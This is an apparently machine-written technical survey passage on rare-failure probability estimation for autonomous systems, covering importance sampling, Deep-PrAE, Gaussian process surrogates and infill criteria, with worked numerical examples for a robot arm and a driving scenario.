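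Dawson and Fan write their simulators as automatically differentiable programs. Each sampling step moves the configuration a short way along the gradient of log p(x) + cost, adds random noise, and then accepts or rejects the move. The gradient directs the search towards likely, costly configurations, and the noise helps it leave a local peak. The method alternates between sampling failures of the current design and sampling designs that handle those failures.

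Dawson and Fan tested their method on problems that included drone formations in wind and a power grid with 80 transmission lines. To check the predicted failures, they ran each repaired design on 100,000 random configurations. For the drones and the grid, two baselines wrongly indicated that the repair had removed every failure. One optimised the design against random conditions, and the other alternated local gradient searches for failures and repairs. Dawson and Fan's method predicted the worst cases accurately with or without gradients. Gradients roughly halved the number of iterations but made each run take two to three times as long, so they were mainly worth using on problems with many variables.

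### Choosing disturbances step by step

In a driving test, other vehicles can act at every time step, so a run with 100 steps has at least 100 variables. A proposal for the whole sequence requires predicting which action will be dangerous at step 60. Choosing that action is easier once the run reaches step 60 and the traffic situation is visible.

Feng and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train the surrounding vehicles to choose dangerous manoeuvres. At most moments in traffic, nothing a neighbouring car does could cause a crash, so the program learns almost nothing from them. Feng and colleagues removed these moments from the training data and joined the remaining critical ones together. They then tested a real automated car on highway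 and urban test tracks, adding the simulated vehicles by augmented reality. They reported that testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in ordinary traffic. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to test environments that adapt to the vehicle under test.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, presented at a 2025 conference, gives a general form of the idea. Its proposal q(x | s) is a normal distribution over the next disturbance x, and neural networks set its centre and spread from the current state s. The operating distribution p(x | s) describes how common each disturbance is in that state. The weight of a run is the product of one ratio per step:

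w = [p(x₁ | s₁) / q(x₁ | s₁)] × [p(x₂ | s₂) / q(x₂ | s₂)] × …

The system's own behaviour, its sensor noise and the physics have the same probabilities under both distributions, so these probabilities cancel in the weight and the tester doesn't need to know them.

In one example, a controller keeps an upside-down pendulum balanced despite random pushes. The pendulum has two failure modes because it can fall to either side, and a single fixed sequence of pushes would favour one of them. The trained proposal pushed the pendulum in whichever direction it was already leaning, and produced falls on both sides. In a comparison of 200 runs per method, random testing produced no failures.

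To train the networks, the method keeps a set of runs and generates a new candidate for each. The candidate replaces the old run if it has a higher importance weight with respect to the failure distribution. Otherwise, it replaces the old run with a probability equal to its weight divided by the old run's weight. The method then adjusts the networks to make the runs it kept more likely. It also replaces the sharp line between pass and fail with a smooth curve, so that near misses count early in training.

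The paper reports more accurate estimates on four systems than random testing and earlier importance sampling methods gave. But errors still multiply over the steps of a run, as they do over the irrelevant variables in the previous section. The weights get worse if the networks push the system at steps where doing so makes no difference.

### How adaptive methods collapse onto one failure mode

Learning from near misses relies on the margin falling gradually on the way to a failure. Suppose the system in the normal example also fails without warning when x is below −3. The margin equals 3 − x until x falls to −3, then drops at once below the failure threshold.

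A first round of 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of including at least one failure below −3. The cross-entropy method keeps that failure, along with about 99 runs from the other side, so the centre moves on average to 1.69 instead of 1.755. A second round of 1,000 runs then has only about a one in 700 chance of including anything below −3. The second mode disappears from the data even though the first round sampled it, the centre settles near 3.28, and the final estimate is half the true probability.

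The tester can detect this case with little computation by calculating the weight that each failure from earlier rounds would have under the final proposal. For a failure at −3, the weight is about 4 million, which clearly indicates that the proposal no longer covers that region. The check works only if an early run hit the second mode, which doesn't happen in the other 26% of cases.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, warn that both cross-entropy and multilevel splitting can underestimate a failure probability without any sign of error. They prove this for a proposal centred on one of two modes, as in the previous section's missed-mode example. Splitting avoids large weights, but it still depends on its copied runs reaching every failure mode. If all the copies descend from runs near one mode, small random changes may never move them across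 the safe region to another.

The guarantees for the MCMC methods don't remove this risk. Sinha and colleagues bound the error of neural bridge sampling by assuming that the chains have mixed well, meaning that they have explored every mode in proportion to its probability. Dawson and Fan prove that their gradient sampler converges in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but their theorem requires the curvature of log p(x) to outweigh that of the cost. If p(x) is a normal distribution, this condition leaves the target with a single peak, so the theorem doesn't cover targets with several modes.

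### A guarantee that allows for missed modes

A tester can still get a valid upper limit on the failure probability when the learned proposal has missed a mode. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, calculate such a limit for sets of starting conditions from which a system should behave safely. Engineers often derive these sets from a simplified model. If the model of a car following another assumes braking at 8 m/s² but the real car brakes at only 3 m/s², some starting points in the set lead to a collision.

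The method first explores the set to find where failures occur. It then draws new runs from a defensive mixture, with a share λ from the operating distribution and the rest from the failure-prone region. With Z for the average score of the N new runs, V for the variance of the scores, and β for the accepted chance of error, the following holds with probability at least 1 − β:

P ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3λ(N − 1))

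The inequality holds no matter how badly the method has learned the failure-prone region, provided the runs in the formula are new. The last term allows for failures those runs missed.

Because of that term, the tester needs many runs when failures are rare. With λ = 0.5 and 95% confidence, the term alone exceeds 0.00135 until the tester has made about 12,800 runs. Certifying a limit of one in a million takes more than 17 million runs. As in random testing, a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs.

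Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on failures that were not very rare. For a simulated quadrotor drone with a failure probability of about 0.0137, a million runs gave an upper limit of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for random testing. In the braking example, with a failure probability of 0.00845, the gap between the upper limit and the true probability shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, compared with about 1/√N for random testing.

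They link the faster rate to an ideal proposal whose scores have no variance. A defensive mixture can't reach that ideal, because some of its runs always come from safe conditions and score 0. The 1/N rate lasts only while the last term dominates. In the braking example, with λ = 0.5, a perfectly learned region and the quadrotor test's confidence level, it would last for up to about 2 million runs. After that, the 1/√N term dominates.

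### What Deep-PrAE guarantees

Arief and colleagues avoid needing proportionally more runs for rarer failures by assuming something about the shape of the failure region. Their method, Deep-PrAE, aims for an estimate that is very unlikely to fall more than a small percentage below the true failure probability P, though it may be too high. In exchange, the number of importance sampling draws grows only with a power of log(1/P), whereas random testing needs a number that grows with 1/P.

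The assumption, orthogonal monotonicity, is that if a configuration fails, every configuration at least as high in all variables also fails. For the robot arm, this would mean that a faster operator is never safer, so a pass at 1.6 m/s would prove every lower speed safe.

Deep-PrAE first collects passes and failures with any sampler, such as cross-entropy or splitting, and trains a neural network to separate them. It then adjusts the network's cut-off until the region labelled safe lies entirely within the region that can be proved safe from the recorded passes, and counts everything else as failure. If the assumption holds, the learned failure region contains the whole true failure region, so the learned region's probability is an upper bound on P.

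The second stage estimates the probability of the learned region by importance sampling. It finds the most likely failure in that region, then repeatedly finds the most likely failure that the earlier ones don't cover. It samples from a mixture of normal distributions, one centred at each of these failures. Arief and colleagues prove that this mixture is efficient when p(x) is normal. These samples don't need the simulator because the network classifies them.

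In the one-sided normal example, suppose the highest passing run so far is at x = 2.6. The method must treat everything above 2.6 as failure, so the upper bound on P is 0.0047, about 3.5 times the true value. A pass at 2.95 lowers the bound to 0.0016. Similarly, a failure at 3.1 proves that everything above 3.1 fails, so P is at least 0.00097. The bounds are looser if the classifier is weak or the runs are poorly placed, but they still hold.

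The bounds can be wrong if the assumption is false. For example, if the arm also fails with people who stand almost still, a pass at 1.0 m/s leads the method to declare 0.1 m/s safe, and the upper bound can fall below the true probability. The guarantee is supposed to protect against hidden failure modes like this one. The bounds can also be wrong if the system's outcome varies between identical runs, because one pass then doesn't prove a configuration safe.

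The bound also tends to loosen as the number of variables grows. When a configuration passes, it proves the safety only of configurations that are no higher in any variable. A pass at the median covers half of all use when there is one variable, but only 1/1,024 of use when there are ten independent variables, each at its median. The tester therefore needs many passes close to the edge of the failure region before the bound becomes useful.

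## Predicting untested configurations with a Gaussian process

Deep-PrAE can classify untested speeds as safe only because it assumes that a slower operator is never in more danger than a faster one. A Gaussian process needs only the weaker assumption that similar configurations tend to give similar margins. It predicts the margin at an untested configuration, with an uncertainty, but proves nothing about that configuration. Its predictions make it useful as a surrogate, a fast statistical model that estimates the results of runs the tester hasn't made.

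### A distribution over response curves

The margin, the smallest distance between the operator and the robot arm, depends on the operator's speed. The tester doesn't know the curve relating the two, and a Gaussian process assigns probabilities to the possible curves. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook, defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint normal distribution. Here, each variable is the margin at one speed.

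The tester has to choose a prior mean and a kernel. The prior mean, μ₀, is the margin the tester expects before any run, here 0.50 m at every speed. The kernel gives the covariance between the margins at two speeds, and so determines how far one result informs its neighbours. The squared-exponential kernel is a common choice:

k(x, x′) = s² × exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here s is the prior standard deviation, 0.20 m, and ℓ is the length scale, 0.5 m/s. The length scale is roughly how far the speed has to change before the margin can change much. With this length scale, the correlation between margins is 0.98 for speeds 0.1 m/s apart, 0.61 for 0.5 m/s, and 0.14 for 1.0 m/s.

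### Updating on one run

After n runs with margins y, the prediction at a new configuration x is a normal distribution with

mean = μ₀ + kᵀ K⁻¹ (y − μ₀)

variance = s² − kᵀ K⁻¹ k

where K is the n × n table of covariances between the tested configurations, and k lists the covariances between x and each of them. With a single run, the formulas reduce to

mean = μ₀ + r × (y − μ₀)

standard deviation = s × √(1 − r²)

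where r is the correlation between x and the tested configuration.

Suppose the first run, at 1.0 m/s, gives a distance of 0.20 m, which is 0.30 m less than expected. At 1.5 m/s, r is 0.61, so the prediction falls by 0.61 × 0.30 ≈ 0.182 m, to 0.318 m. The chance of failure is the predicted probability that the distance is at or below the 0.10 m threshold.

| Speed | Predicted distance | Predicted chance of failure |
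|---|---|---|
| Any speed, before the run | 0.500 ± 0.200 m | 2.3% |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.200 m, known | 0% |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.318 ± 0.159 m | 8.5% |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.459 ± 0.198 m | 3.5% |

If the arm behaves the same way every time, it either fails at 1.5 m/s or doesn't, and the 8.5% expresses the tester's uncertainty about which. The share of movements that end in failure is a different quantity, because it also depends on how often operators use each speed.

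The prior strongly affects these chances, especially far from the data. If the tester had started with a standard deviation of 0.10 m instead of 0.20 m, the predicted chance at 2.0 m/s would be 0.014% instead of 3.5%. The run has a smaller effect, raising the chance from 2.3% to 3.5% under the wider prior and from 0.003% to 0.014% under the narrower one.

A second run at 2.0 m/s narrows the prediction at 1.5 m/s to ±0.119 m. If that run gives a margin of 0.40 m, the predicted margin at 1.5 m/s is 0.286 m and the chance of failure is 5.8%. If it gives 0.15 m, the predicted margin is 0.153 m and the chance of failure is 33%. The uncertainty is the same in both cases because the variance formula contains the tested speeds but not the measured margins. Pramanick and Karvonen (2026), in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, warn that this can make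 the stated uncertainty unreliable when the Gaussian process is a poor model of the system. Even a very surprising result doesn't widen the predictions unless the tester revises the kernel.

### When identical runs give different results

The update above assumes that the margin at 1.0 m/s is exactly 0.20 m. With a real operator, or random sensor errors in the simulator, a second run at the same speed would give a different margin. The usual remedy is to add a noise variance to each diagonal entry of K, so the prediction no longer has to pass through every result.

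If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 m, the run at 1.0 m/s moves the prediction there only 80% of the way to the measured value, giving 0.26 m. At 1.5 m/s, the predicted average distance is now 0.354 ± 0.168 m, with a 6.5% chance of being at or below the threshold. The next run at that speed has a higher chance of failing, 9.7%, because a single run can fall below the threshold even if the average doesn't. A tester estimating the failure probability needs the 9.7% figure, since every use of the system is a single run.

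*Gaussian Process Regression Networks* (2011) notes that standard Gaussian process regression assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. If the arm behaves predictably around slow operators and erratically around fast ones, a single noise level will be too high at low speeds and too low at high speeds, where failures are most likely.

### When a run returns only pass or fail

A pass or a fail isn't normally distributed around anything, so the tester models a hidden score z instead and converts it to a failure chance with the logistic function:

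chance of failure = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of z = 0 means a probability of 50%, and z = −4.6 means 1%. The Gaussian process now describes how z varies with the configuration. The formulas for the mean and variance no longer apply exactly, because the observations are passes and failures rather than values of z.

*Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues, 2019) handles this with a Laplace approximation, which replaces the exact distribution of the scores with a normal distribution centred on its peak. Moss and colleagues use a simpler method for their runway detector. They replace the labels 0 and 1 with numbers slightly inside that range, convert these to scores and apply the ordinary formulas. If the labels become 0.01 and 0.99, for example, every pass gets a score of −4.6 and every failure a score of 4.6.

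Moss and colleagues set the prior mean of the score to zero to represent no prior knowledge of failures. A configuration far from any run therefore has a predicted 50% chance of failure. This is a cautious starting point for a search, but a tester who averaged such predictions for a mature system would greatly overestimate how often it fails.

Batsch and colleagues simulated a car with a radar sensor approaching slow traffic in a bend. They varied the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the angle covered by the radar, and recorded whether the vehicles collided. They trained the classifier on 90 runs, once with random configurations and once with evenly spread ones. It misclassified none of 10 held-out runs in the first case and one of 10 in the second. However, ten correct predictions out of ten are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 26%. The gap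 between the two classifiers' estimated boundaries of the unsafe region is a better indication of accuracy. The boundaries lay up to 4.5 units apart (in a distance that mixes km/h and degrees), and this gap shrank to 1.25 with ten times as many runs.

When a margin is available, modelling it is usually better than modelling pass or fail. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024), a study from the self-driving car company Waymo, gives two reasons: a graded score gives the surrogate more information to interpolate from, and the tester can change the failure threshold later without fitting a new model.

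### Sudden jumps in behaviour

The squared-exponential kernel allows only very smooth curves. Suppose the arm's camera software loses track of anyone moving faster than 1.55 m/s, so the distance drops from 0.40 m to 0.05 m. The tester's only run, at 1.5 m/s, gave 0.40 m. The surrogate predicts 0.40 ± 0.04 m at 1.6 m/s and puts the chance of failure below one in ten trillion, although the arm fails every time at that speed.

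A rougher kernel increases the surrogate's uncertainty. Moss and colleagues use the Matérn 1/2 kernel, whose correlation is exp(−distance/ℓ), because it allows more variation between neighbouring configurations. With the same run and length scale, it gives a 0.3% chance of failure at 1.6 m/s. That is still wrong, but a test there no longer looks pointless. Other options include the Gibbs kernel, whose length scale can differ between regions, and deep Gaussian processes, which *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) describes as a promising and more flexible alternative. Whichever kernel is used, the tester needs runs on both sides of a jump to locate it.

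The problem is worst when the margin is flat on either side of the jump. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2025) tested a simulated car transmission for a particular sequence of gears. A gear is either right or wrong, so almost every run returned the same score, and the surrogate had no slope to fit. In 20 attempts of up to 1,000 runs each, standard Bayesian optimisation never found the sequence. A method that uses no surrogate and alternates between random points and extreme settings found it in 30% of attempts.

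### A wrong length scale

The 0.5 m/s length scale was a guess. Other guesses give very different predictions at 1.5 m/s from the same run at 1.0 m/s:

| Length scale | Predicted distance at 1.5 m/s | Predicted chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.500 ± 0.200 m | 2.3% |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.318 ± 0.159 m | 8.5% |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.235 ± 0.094 m | 7.5% |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.209 ± 0.049 m | 1.3% |

If the length scale is too short, neighbouring runs have almost no effect on the surrogate's predictions, and its uncertainty estimates are too high. If it is too long, the estimates are too low, which is more dangerous in safety testing because the tester may stop searching a region where the predictions are still unreliable. *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression* states that the predicted variance equals the expected squared error only if the assumed prior and noise model are correct.

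Testers usually estimate the length scale from the runs by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed margins most probable. For n noise-free runs, this means maximising

−½ (y − μ₀)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − μ₀) − ½ log det K − (n/2) log 2π

The first term rewards a kernel that fits the results, and the second penalises one flexible enough to fit almost anything. The method needs several runs, because a single run has the same likelihood under every length scale. The run at 1.0 m/s therefore can't help the tester choose between the rows of the table.

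Setting the length scale too long can inflate the noise estimate. *Regression* gives an example using data from a process with a length scale of 1 and a noise level of 0.1. With the length scale fixed at 3, the best-fitting noise level rose to 0.89, and the model treated most of the variation as noise around a slow curve. In a safety test, this could hide a narrow failure region because the surrogate would attribute the low margins there to noise. The likelihood was clearly higher for the correct settings in the example, but comparing likelihoods can identify them only when the runs are close enough together to show the variation.

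The maximum-likelihood estimate of the length scale doesn't always settle on one value as the number of runs increases. Pramanick and Karvonen prove that it keeps growing for some very smooth response curves, in the case of a single input without noise.

### Checking the predictions on held-out runs

To check the surrogate's uncertainty estimates, the tester leaves some runs out of the fit and predicts them. The tester then divides each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation, including noise, to get a standardised error. These standardised errors should average about 0, with a standard deviation of about 1, and about 95% of them should lie between −1.96 and 1.96. Out of 40 held-out runs, about two should fall outside that range. Seven or more would fall outside by chance less than 1% of the time, so a tester who sees that many should conclude that the surrogate is overconfident.

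The log loss combines accuracy and uncertainty in one number, and lower is better. With μ for the predicted mean and v for the predicted variance, it is

½ log(2πv) + (y − μ)² / (2v)

Suppose a held-out run at 1.5 m/s gives 0.05 m. The surrogate with a length scale of 2.0 m/s predicted 0.209 m, and the one with a length scale of 0.5 m/s predicted 0.318 m. The first prediction is closer, but it misses by 3.2 of its own standard deviations, compared with 1.7 for the second, and its log loss is higher, at 3.14 compared with 0.50.

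A surrogate can pass these checks and still be inaccurate near the failure boundary, because most runs from ordinary use are far from it. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* points out that such inaccuracy leads to misclassified configurations and a biased failure estimate. The tester should therefore also group held-out runs by predicted chance of failure and compare each group's prediction with its actual failure rate. Among 100 runs with a predicted chance of 10%, about 10 should fail, give or take 3.

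This check doesn't work when the predicted chance of failure is very small. A hundred runs with a predicted chance of 0.1% would probably include no failures even if the true rate were 0.5%. Distinguishing the two takes thousands of runs, which is the same problem random testing has.

If an infill criterion chose the original tests, the tester also needs to check the model on some fresh runs that the criterion didn't choose. The original tests cluster around suspected failures, so a run left out of a cluster still has close neighbours in the fit, and the model will predict it better than a run in an unexplored region.

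### The cost in runs and variables

Fitting a Gaussian process to n runs means solving equations with the n × n matrix K. The computing time grows with n³, so fitting ten times as many runs takes about a thousand times as long. Fitting time is seldom the main obstacle in safety testing. If each simulation takes one minute, 1,000 simulations take about 17 hours, while the matrix calculation takes less than a second. Sinha and colleagues at Waymo fit their surrogate to only tens of runs, and they spend more computing time choosing the next tests from 44,911 recorded driving segments than fitting the surrogate.

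The number of variables is a bigger problem. With a length scale of 0.5 m/s, five runs spaced one length scale apart cover the operator's range of 0 to 2 m/s. The same spacing takes 3,125 runs for five variables and almost 10 million for ten.

These figures assume that every variable matters equally, which is rarely true. If each variable has its own length scale, fitting the surrogate can show which ones hardly affect the margin, and those add little to the number of runs required. In *Scenario Optimisation and Sensitivity Analysis for Safe Automated Driving Using Gaussian Processes*, Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2021) use the fitted surrogate to calculate how much each variable contributes to the variation in outcomes.

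Gaussian processes can handle many variables if there is enough data. In an example from *Regression*, a Gaussian process predicted the torque at a joint of a real robot arm from 21 variables. Its mean squared error was 1.1% of the variance in the torque, compared with 7.5% for linear regression. But it had 44,484 training examples, too many for the exact calculation to be practical, so it used an approximation based on 4,096 of them.

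### Local surrogates

One way to cope with many variables is to model only a small part of the space at a time. TuRBO, which Ramezani and colleagues adapted for falsification, fits a Gaussian process inside a box around the configuration with the worst margin found so far. It doubles the size of the box after repeated improvements and halves it when the search stops improving.

Ramezani and colleagues compared TuRBO with a global Gaussian process and with the surrogate-free method that alternates between random points and extreme settings. They gave each method 20 attempts of up to 1,000 runs. The table shows the share of attempts that found a failure and, in brackets, the average number of runs in successful attempts. The TuRBO results are for its default infill criterion.

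| Problem | Variables | Global surrogate | TuRBO | No surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission, failures away from the edges | 40 | 0% | 100% (248) | 0% |
| Transmission, failures away from the edges | 10 | 0% | 95% (126) | 0% |
| Transmission, failures at extreme settings | 10 | 100% (47) | 35% (511) | 100% (5) |
| Neural network, failures at extreme settings | 12 | 100% (283) | 25% (445) | 100% (83) |

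Accurate prediction explains little of the global surrogate's success. With many variables, the surrogate is most uncertain at the edges of the space, so the search keeps testing there and succeeds when the failures happen to be there. The method without a surrogate found the same failures in fewer runs. TuRBO did much better on failures in the interior, although a line search without a surrogate solved the 40-variable problem in 75 runs on average.

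These results concern finding one failure. TuRBO's local model doesn't cover the rest of the space, so a tester can't use it alone to estimate a failure probability.

### Neural networks as surrogates

Neural networks scale better to large data sets than Gaussian processes, but a standard network gives a prediction without a measure of uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network replaces each weight with a probability distribution. The tester draws several sets of weights from these distributions, and the spread of the resulting predictions measures the uncertainty.

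*Surrogate Reloaded* (Montero González, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared the two kinds of network on a simulated parking task in which about 2% of recorded runs failed. Each network guided 50 searches of 50 test episodes each. The Bayesian network found an average of 19.1 failures per search, compared with 15.0 for the standard one, and the failures it found were more varied.

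On held-out data, however, the Bayesian network recognised only 31% of the failures, compared with 48% for the standard network. It did better in the search because 19% of the configurations it flagged did fail, compared with 11% for the standard network. Fewer false alarms help a search for faults, but the missed failures would make an estimate of the failure probability less accurate. The comparison favours the Bayesian network somewhat, since Montero González tried 144 settings for it but used the standard network as previous researchers had trained it.

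The search used only the predicted chance of failure, not the uncertainty around it, so the result isn't evidence that the Bayesian network's uncertainty is well calibrated. The thesis leaves ensembles for future work. An ensemble is several standard networks, each trained from a different random start, and the uncertainty is measured by how much their predictions differ. Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one, which is still little compared with running the simulations if each takes a minute. But all five learn from the same runs, so they can all make the same wrong prediction in a region where the tester has no data.

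## Infill criteria: choosing the next configuration to test

An infill criterion combines the surrogate's predicted margin and uncertainty for each untested configuration into one score. The tester runs the configuration with the best score, refits the surrogate with the new result and recalculates the scores. Machine learning researchers call the criterion an acquisition function, and reliability engineers call it a learning function.

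The surrogate needs some initial runs before its scores are meaningful, and testers usually spread these over the ranges of the variables. In *Sequential design of computer experiments* (2010), Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of ten initial runs per variable, but they call the best number a largely open question.

The right criterion depends on whether the tester wants to find the worst case, locate the edge of the failure region or estimate the failure probability. Suppose the robot arm's failure threshold is 0.10 m and the smallest distance so far is 0.15 m. The tester has to choose between two candidates for the next run. The surrogate predicts 0.12 ± 0.01 m for candidate P and 0.60 ± 0.30 m for candidate Q. P will almost certainly give the smallest distance yet but will probably pass. Q will probably pass too, but the tester knows very little about it.

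### Searching for the worst case

Expected improvement is the average amount by which the next run would beat the lowest margin so far, b, counting a run that doesn't beat it as zero. With μ for the predicted margin and σ for its standard deviation,

expected improvement = (b − μ) × Φ((b − μ)/σ) + σ × φ((b − μ)/σ)

where φ is the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a value. Candidate P scores 0.030 m, since it will almost certainly come in about 0.03 m below the record. Candidate Q has only a 7% chance of beating the record, though it could do so by a lot, and it scores 0.009 m. The tester would run P.

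Probability of improvement ignores the size of the gain and uses only the chance of falling below a target τ:

probability of improvement = Φ((τ − μ)/σ)

For a tester who wants a failure, the failure threshold is a better target than the current record of 0.15 m, because a new record that still passes is of little use. Q is then the better choice, with a 4.8% chance of crossing the threshold compared with 2.3% for P. If the target were the current record, P would be the better choice, with a 99.9% chance of beating it compared with 7% for Q.

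The lower confidence bound is an optimistic guess at how bad a configuration might be, and the tester runs the configuration with the lowest value:

lower confidence bound = μ − k × σ

With k = 2, the bound is 0.10 m for P and 0.00 m for Q, so the tester would run Q. With k below about 1.66, the tester would run P instead. Ramezani and colleagues use a k that grows slowly with the number of runs but stays below 1 throughout their budget of 1,000 runs, so their version would choose P.

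Thompson sampling uses randomness to balance exploration and exploitation. The tester draws one random response curve from the surrogate and runs the configuration where that curve is lowest. If the margins of P and Q are uncorrelated, Q would be chosen over P in about one draw in 18.

### Locating the edge of the failure region

A tester who wants to map the failure region needs to know on which side of the threshold each configuration falls. The U score measures how clearly the surrogate separates a configuration from the threshold T:

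U = |μ − T| / σ

The tester runs the configuration with the lowest score. Candidate P scores 2 and Q scores 1.67, so Q is next. Bect and colleagues show that the surrogate has a Φ(−U) chance of putting a configuration on the wrong side of the failure threshold, which is 2.3% for P and 4.8% for Q. The score also works before the tester has seen any failures. *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026) gives this as an advantage over an earlier criterion based on entropy.

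Echard and colleagues introduced the U score in 2011 as part of AK-MCS, which combines a Gaussian process (or kriging) with Monte Carlo estimation. AK-MCS draws a large pool of configurations from the operating distribution and chooses tests only from that pool. This keeps the search away from configurations that lie on the predicted edge, where U is 0, but practically never occur. Within the pool, however, a common configuration and a rare one with the same U score have equal priority.

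Three other criteria also look for configurations that are both uncertain and close to the threshold:

straddle = 1.96σ − |μ − T|

expected feasibility = average of max(0, 2σ − |m − T|)

Ranjan criterion = average of max(0, (2σ)² − (m − T)²)

Here m is the unknown margin, and the averages are taken over the surrogate's predictive distribution for m. Bichon and colleagues proposed expected feasibility in 2008, and Ranjan and colleagues published their criterion the same year. Both criteria favour large uncertainties much more strongly than the U score does. Q scores best on all three. If Q's uncertainty were 0.24 metres instead of 0.30 metres, P would have the better U score (2 against 2.08), but expected feasibility would still be about 20 times as high for Q as for P.

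### Reducing the error of the failure probability

Misclassifying a common configuration distorts the estimated failure probability more than misclassifying a rare one. Suppose the operating density is 0.5 at P and 0.01 at Q. Multiplying each density by the chance of misclassification gives 0.0114 for P and 0.0005 for Q, so the tester should run P, even though Q is more likely to be misclassified.

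| Criterion | Better score | Candidate P | Candidate Q | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | higher | 0.030 | 0.009 | P |
| Probability of a new record | higher | 99.9% | 7% | P |
| Probability of failure | higher | 2.3% | 4.8% | Q |
| Lower confidence bound, k = 2 | lower | 0.10 | 0.00 | Q |
| U score | lower | 2 | 1.67 | Q |
| Straddle | higher | −0.0004 | 0.088 | Q |
| Expected feasibility | higher | 0.004 | 0.16 | Q |
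| Ranjan criterion | higher | 0.0001 | 0.14 | Q |
| Misclassification × operating density | higher | 0.0114 | 0.0005 | P |

This weighting still treats each configuration separately, although a run also improves the predictions for its neighbours. Stepwise uncertainty reduction (SUR) takes both effects into account. Vazquez and Bect published an early version in 2009. One form of the criterion is

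J(x) = expected value of ∫ p(y) × c(y) dy after a test at x

where c(y) is the chance that the updated surrogate will misclassify configuration y. The tester doesn't know the result of the test in advance, so the calculation averages over the results the surrogate considers possible. The tester then runs the x with the lowest J(x).

For example, suppose the surrogate predicts exactly 0.10 m at 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8 m/s. All three speeds have a U score of 0 and a 50% chance of misclassification, so the U score can't rank them. Suppose also that the surrogate's errors have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring speeds and 0.7 between 1.6 and 1.8 m/s. A test at 1.7 m/s removes the uncertainty at that speed and reduces the expected chance of misclassification at each of the other two to 14%. If the three speeds are equally common, the average is 9.6%. A test at 1.6 m/s leaves 14% at 1.7 m/s and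 25% at 1.8 m/s, for an average of 13.2%, so the middle speed is the best one to test. But if operators move at 1.6 m/s 80% of the time and at each of the other speeds 10% of the time, 1.6 m/s is the better choice, because testing it reduces the weighted average to 4.0%, compared with 12.9% for a test at 1.7 m/s.

Bect and colleagues derive the criterion from the expected squared error of the estimated failure probability. The ideal plan would account for every remaining test, but computing it is impractical for more than a few steps, so they choose each test as if it were the last. Even with this simplification, they found no usable formula for the squared error, so they minimise upper bounds on it. J(x) comes from one of these bounds.

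SUR requires far more computation than the other criteria. Choosing one test from a pool of 10,000 configurations, with 12 possible results per test, takes 1.2 billion predictions. Bect and colleagues cut this to 480,000 by considering only the 200 configurations with the highest chance of misclassification, and report almost no loss in performance. Chevalier and colleagues (2014) derived formulas that reduce the computation further and extend the method to choosing several tests at a time.

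*Consistency of some sequential experimental design strategies for excursion set estimation* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, SUR removes all uncertainty about such a region as the number of tests grows. The proof assumes that the system's responses follow the Gaussian process model, so the result is not guaranteed to hold if the kernel is badly chosen. *Adaptive Design of Experiments for Conservative Estimation of Excursion Sets* (2016) adapts SUR for testers who consider one kind of error worse than the other. In safety testing, such a tester would declare a region safe only if it very probably contains no failures, and would choose tests that allow that region to grow.

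### Why tests cluster in one failure mode

Expected improvement favours only runs that could give a smaller distance than the smallest found so far. Suppose the arm has now failed at 1.9 m/s with a distance of 0.02 m. The surrogate predicts 0.03 ± 0.02 m at a nearby speed, and 0.08 ± 0.02 m for an operator who stands almost still. The second candidate has an 84% chance of revealing a new failure mode, but almost no chance of going below 0.02 m, so its expected improvement is about 500 times lower than that of the nearby speed. The tester would keep testing speeds around 1.9 m/s, where the arm is already almost certain to fail.

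The U score avoids this problem because it is 1 for the slow operator and 3.5 for the nearby speed. However, it can miss a failure mode that the surrogate confidently predicts to be safe. If the surrogate made that mistake about the slow operator, the U score there would be high, and the search would never run the test that could correct the prediction.

Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, measured how often this happens on problems with known failure modes. One problem extends the two-mode normal example to 20 variables, only two of which matter. The system fails if the first variable is above 3 or below −3, or if the second is above 3.25 or below −3.5. Yeh counted a mode as learned if its estimated probability was within a factor of two of the true one.

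How a method searched for the best-scoring configuration had a large effect on whether it learned every failure mode. On three problems with four failure modes each, a method that used gradient search from several starting points left at least one mode unlearned in 59 of 60 runs. AK-MCS, which only searches its pool of candidates, did so less often. All 198 runs in the study that left a mode unlearned underestimated the failure probability.

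Bect and colleagues called it sub-optimal to search only within a pool of configurations, because a configuration outside the pool can sometimes be more informative. In Yeh's comparisons, a more elaborate search outside the pool never beat the pool methods on accuracy, tying in 23 comparisons and losing in 21.

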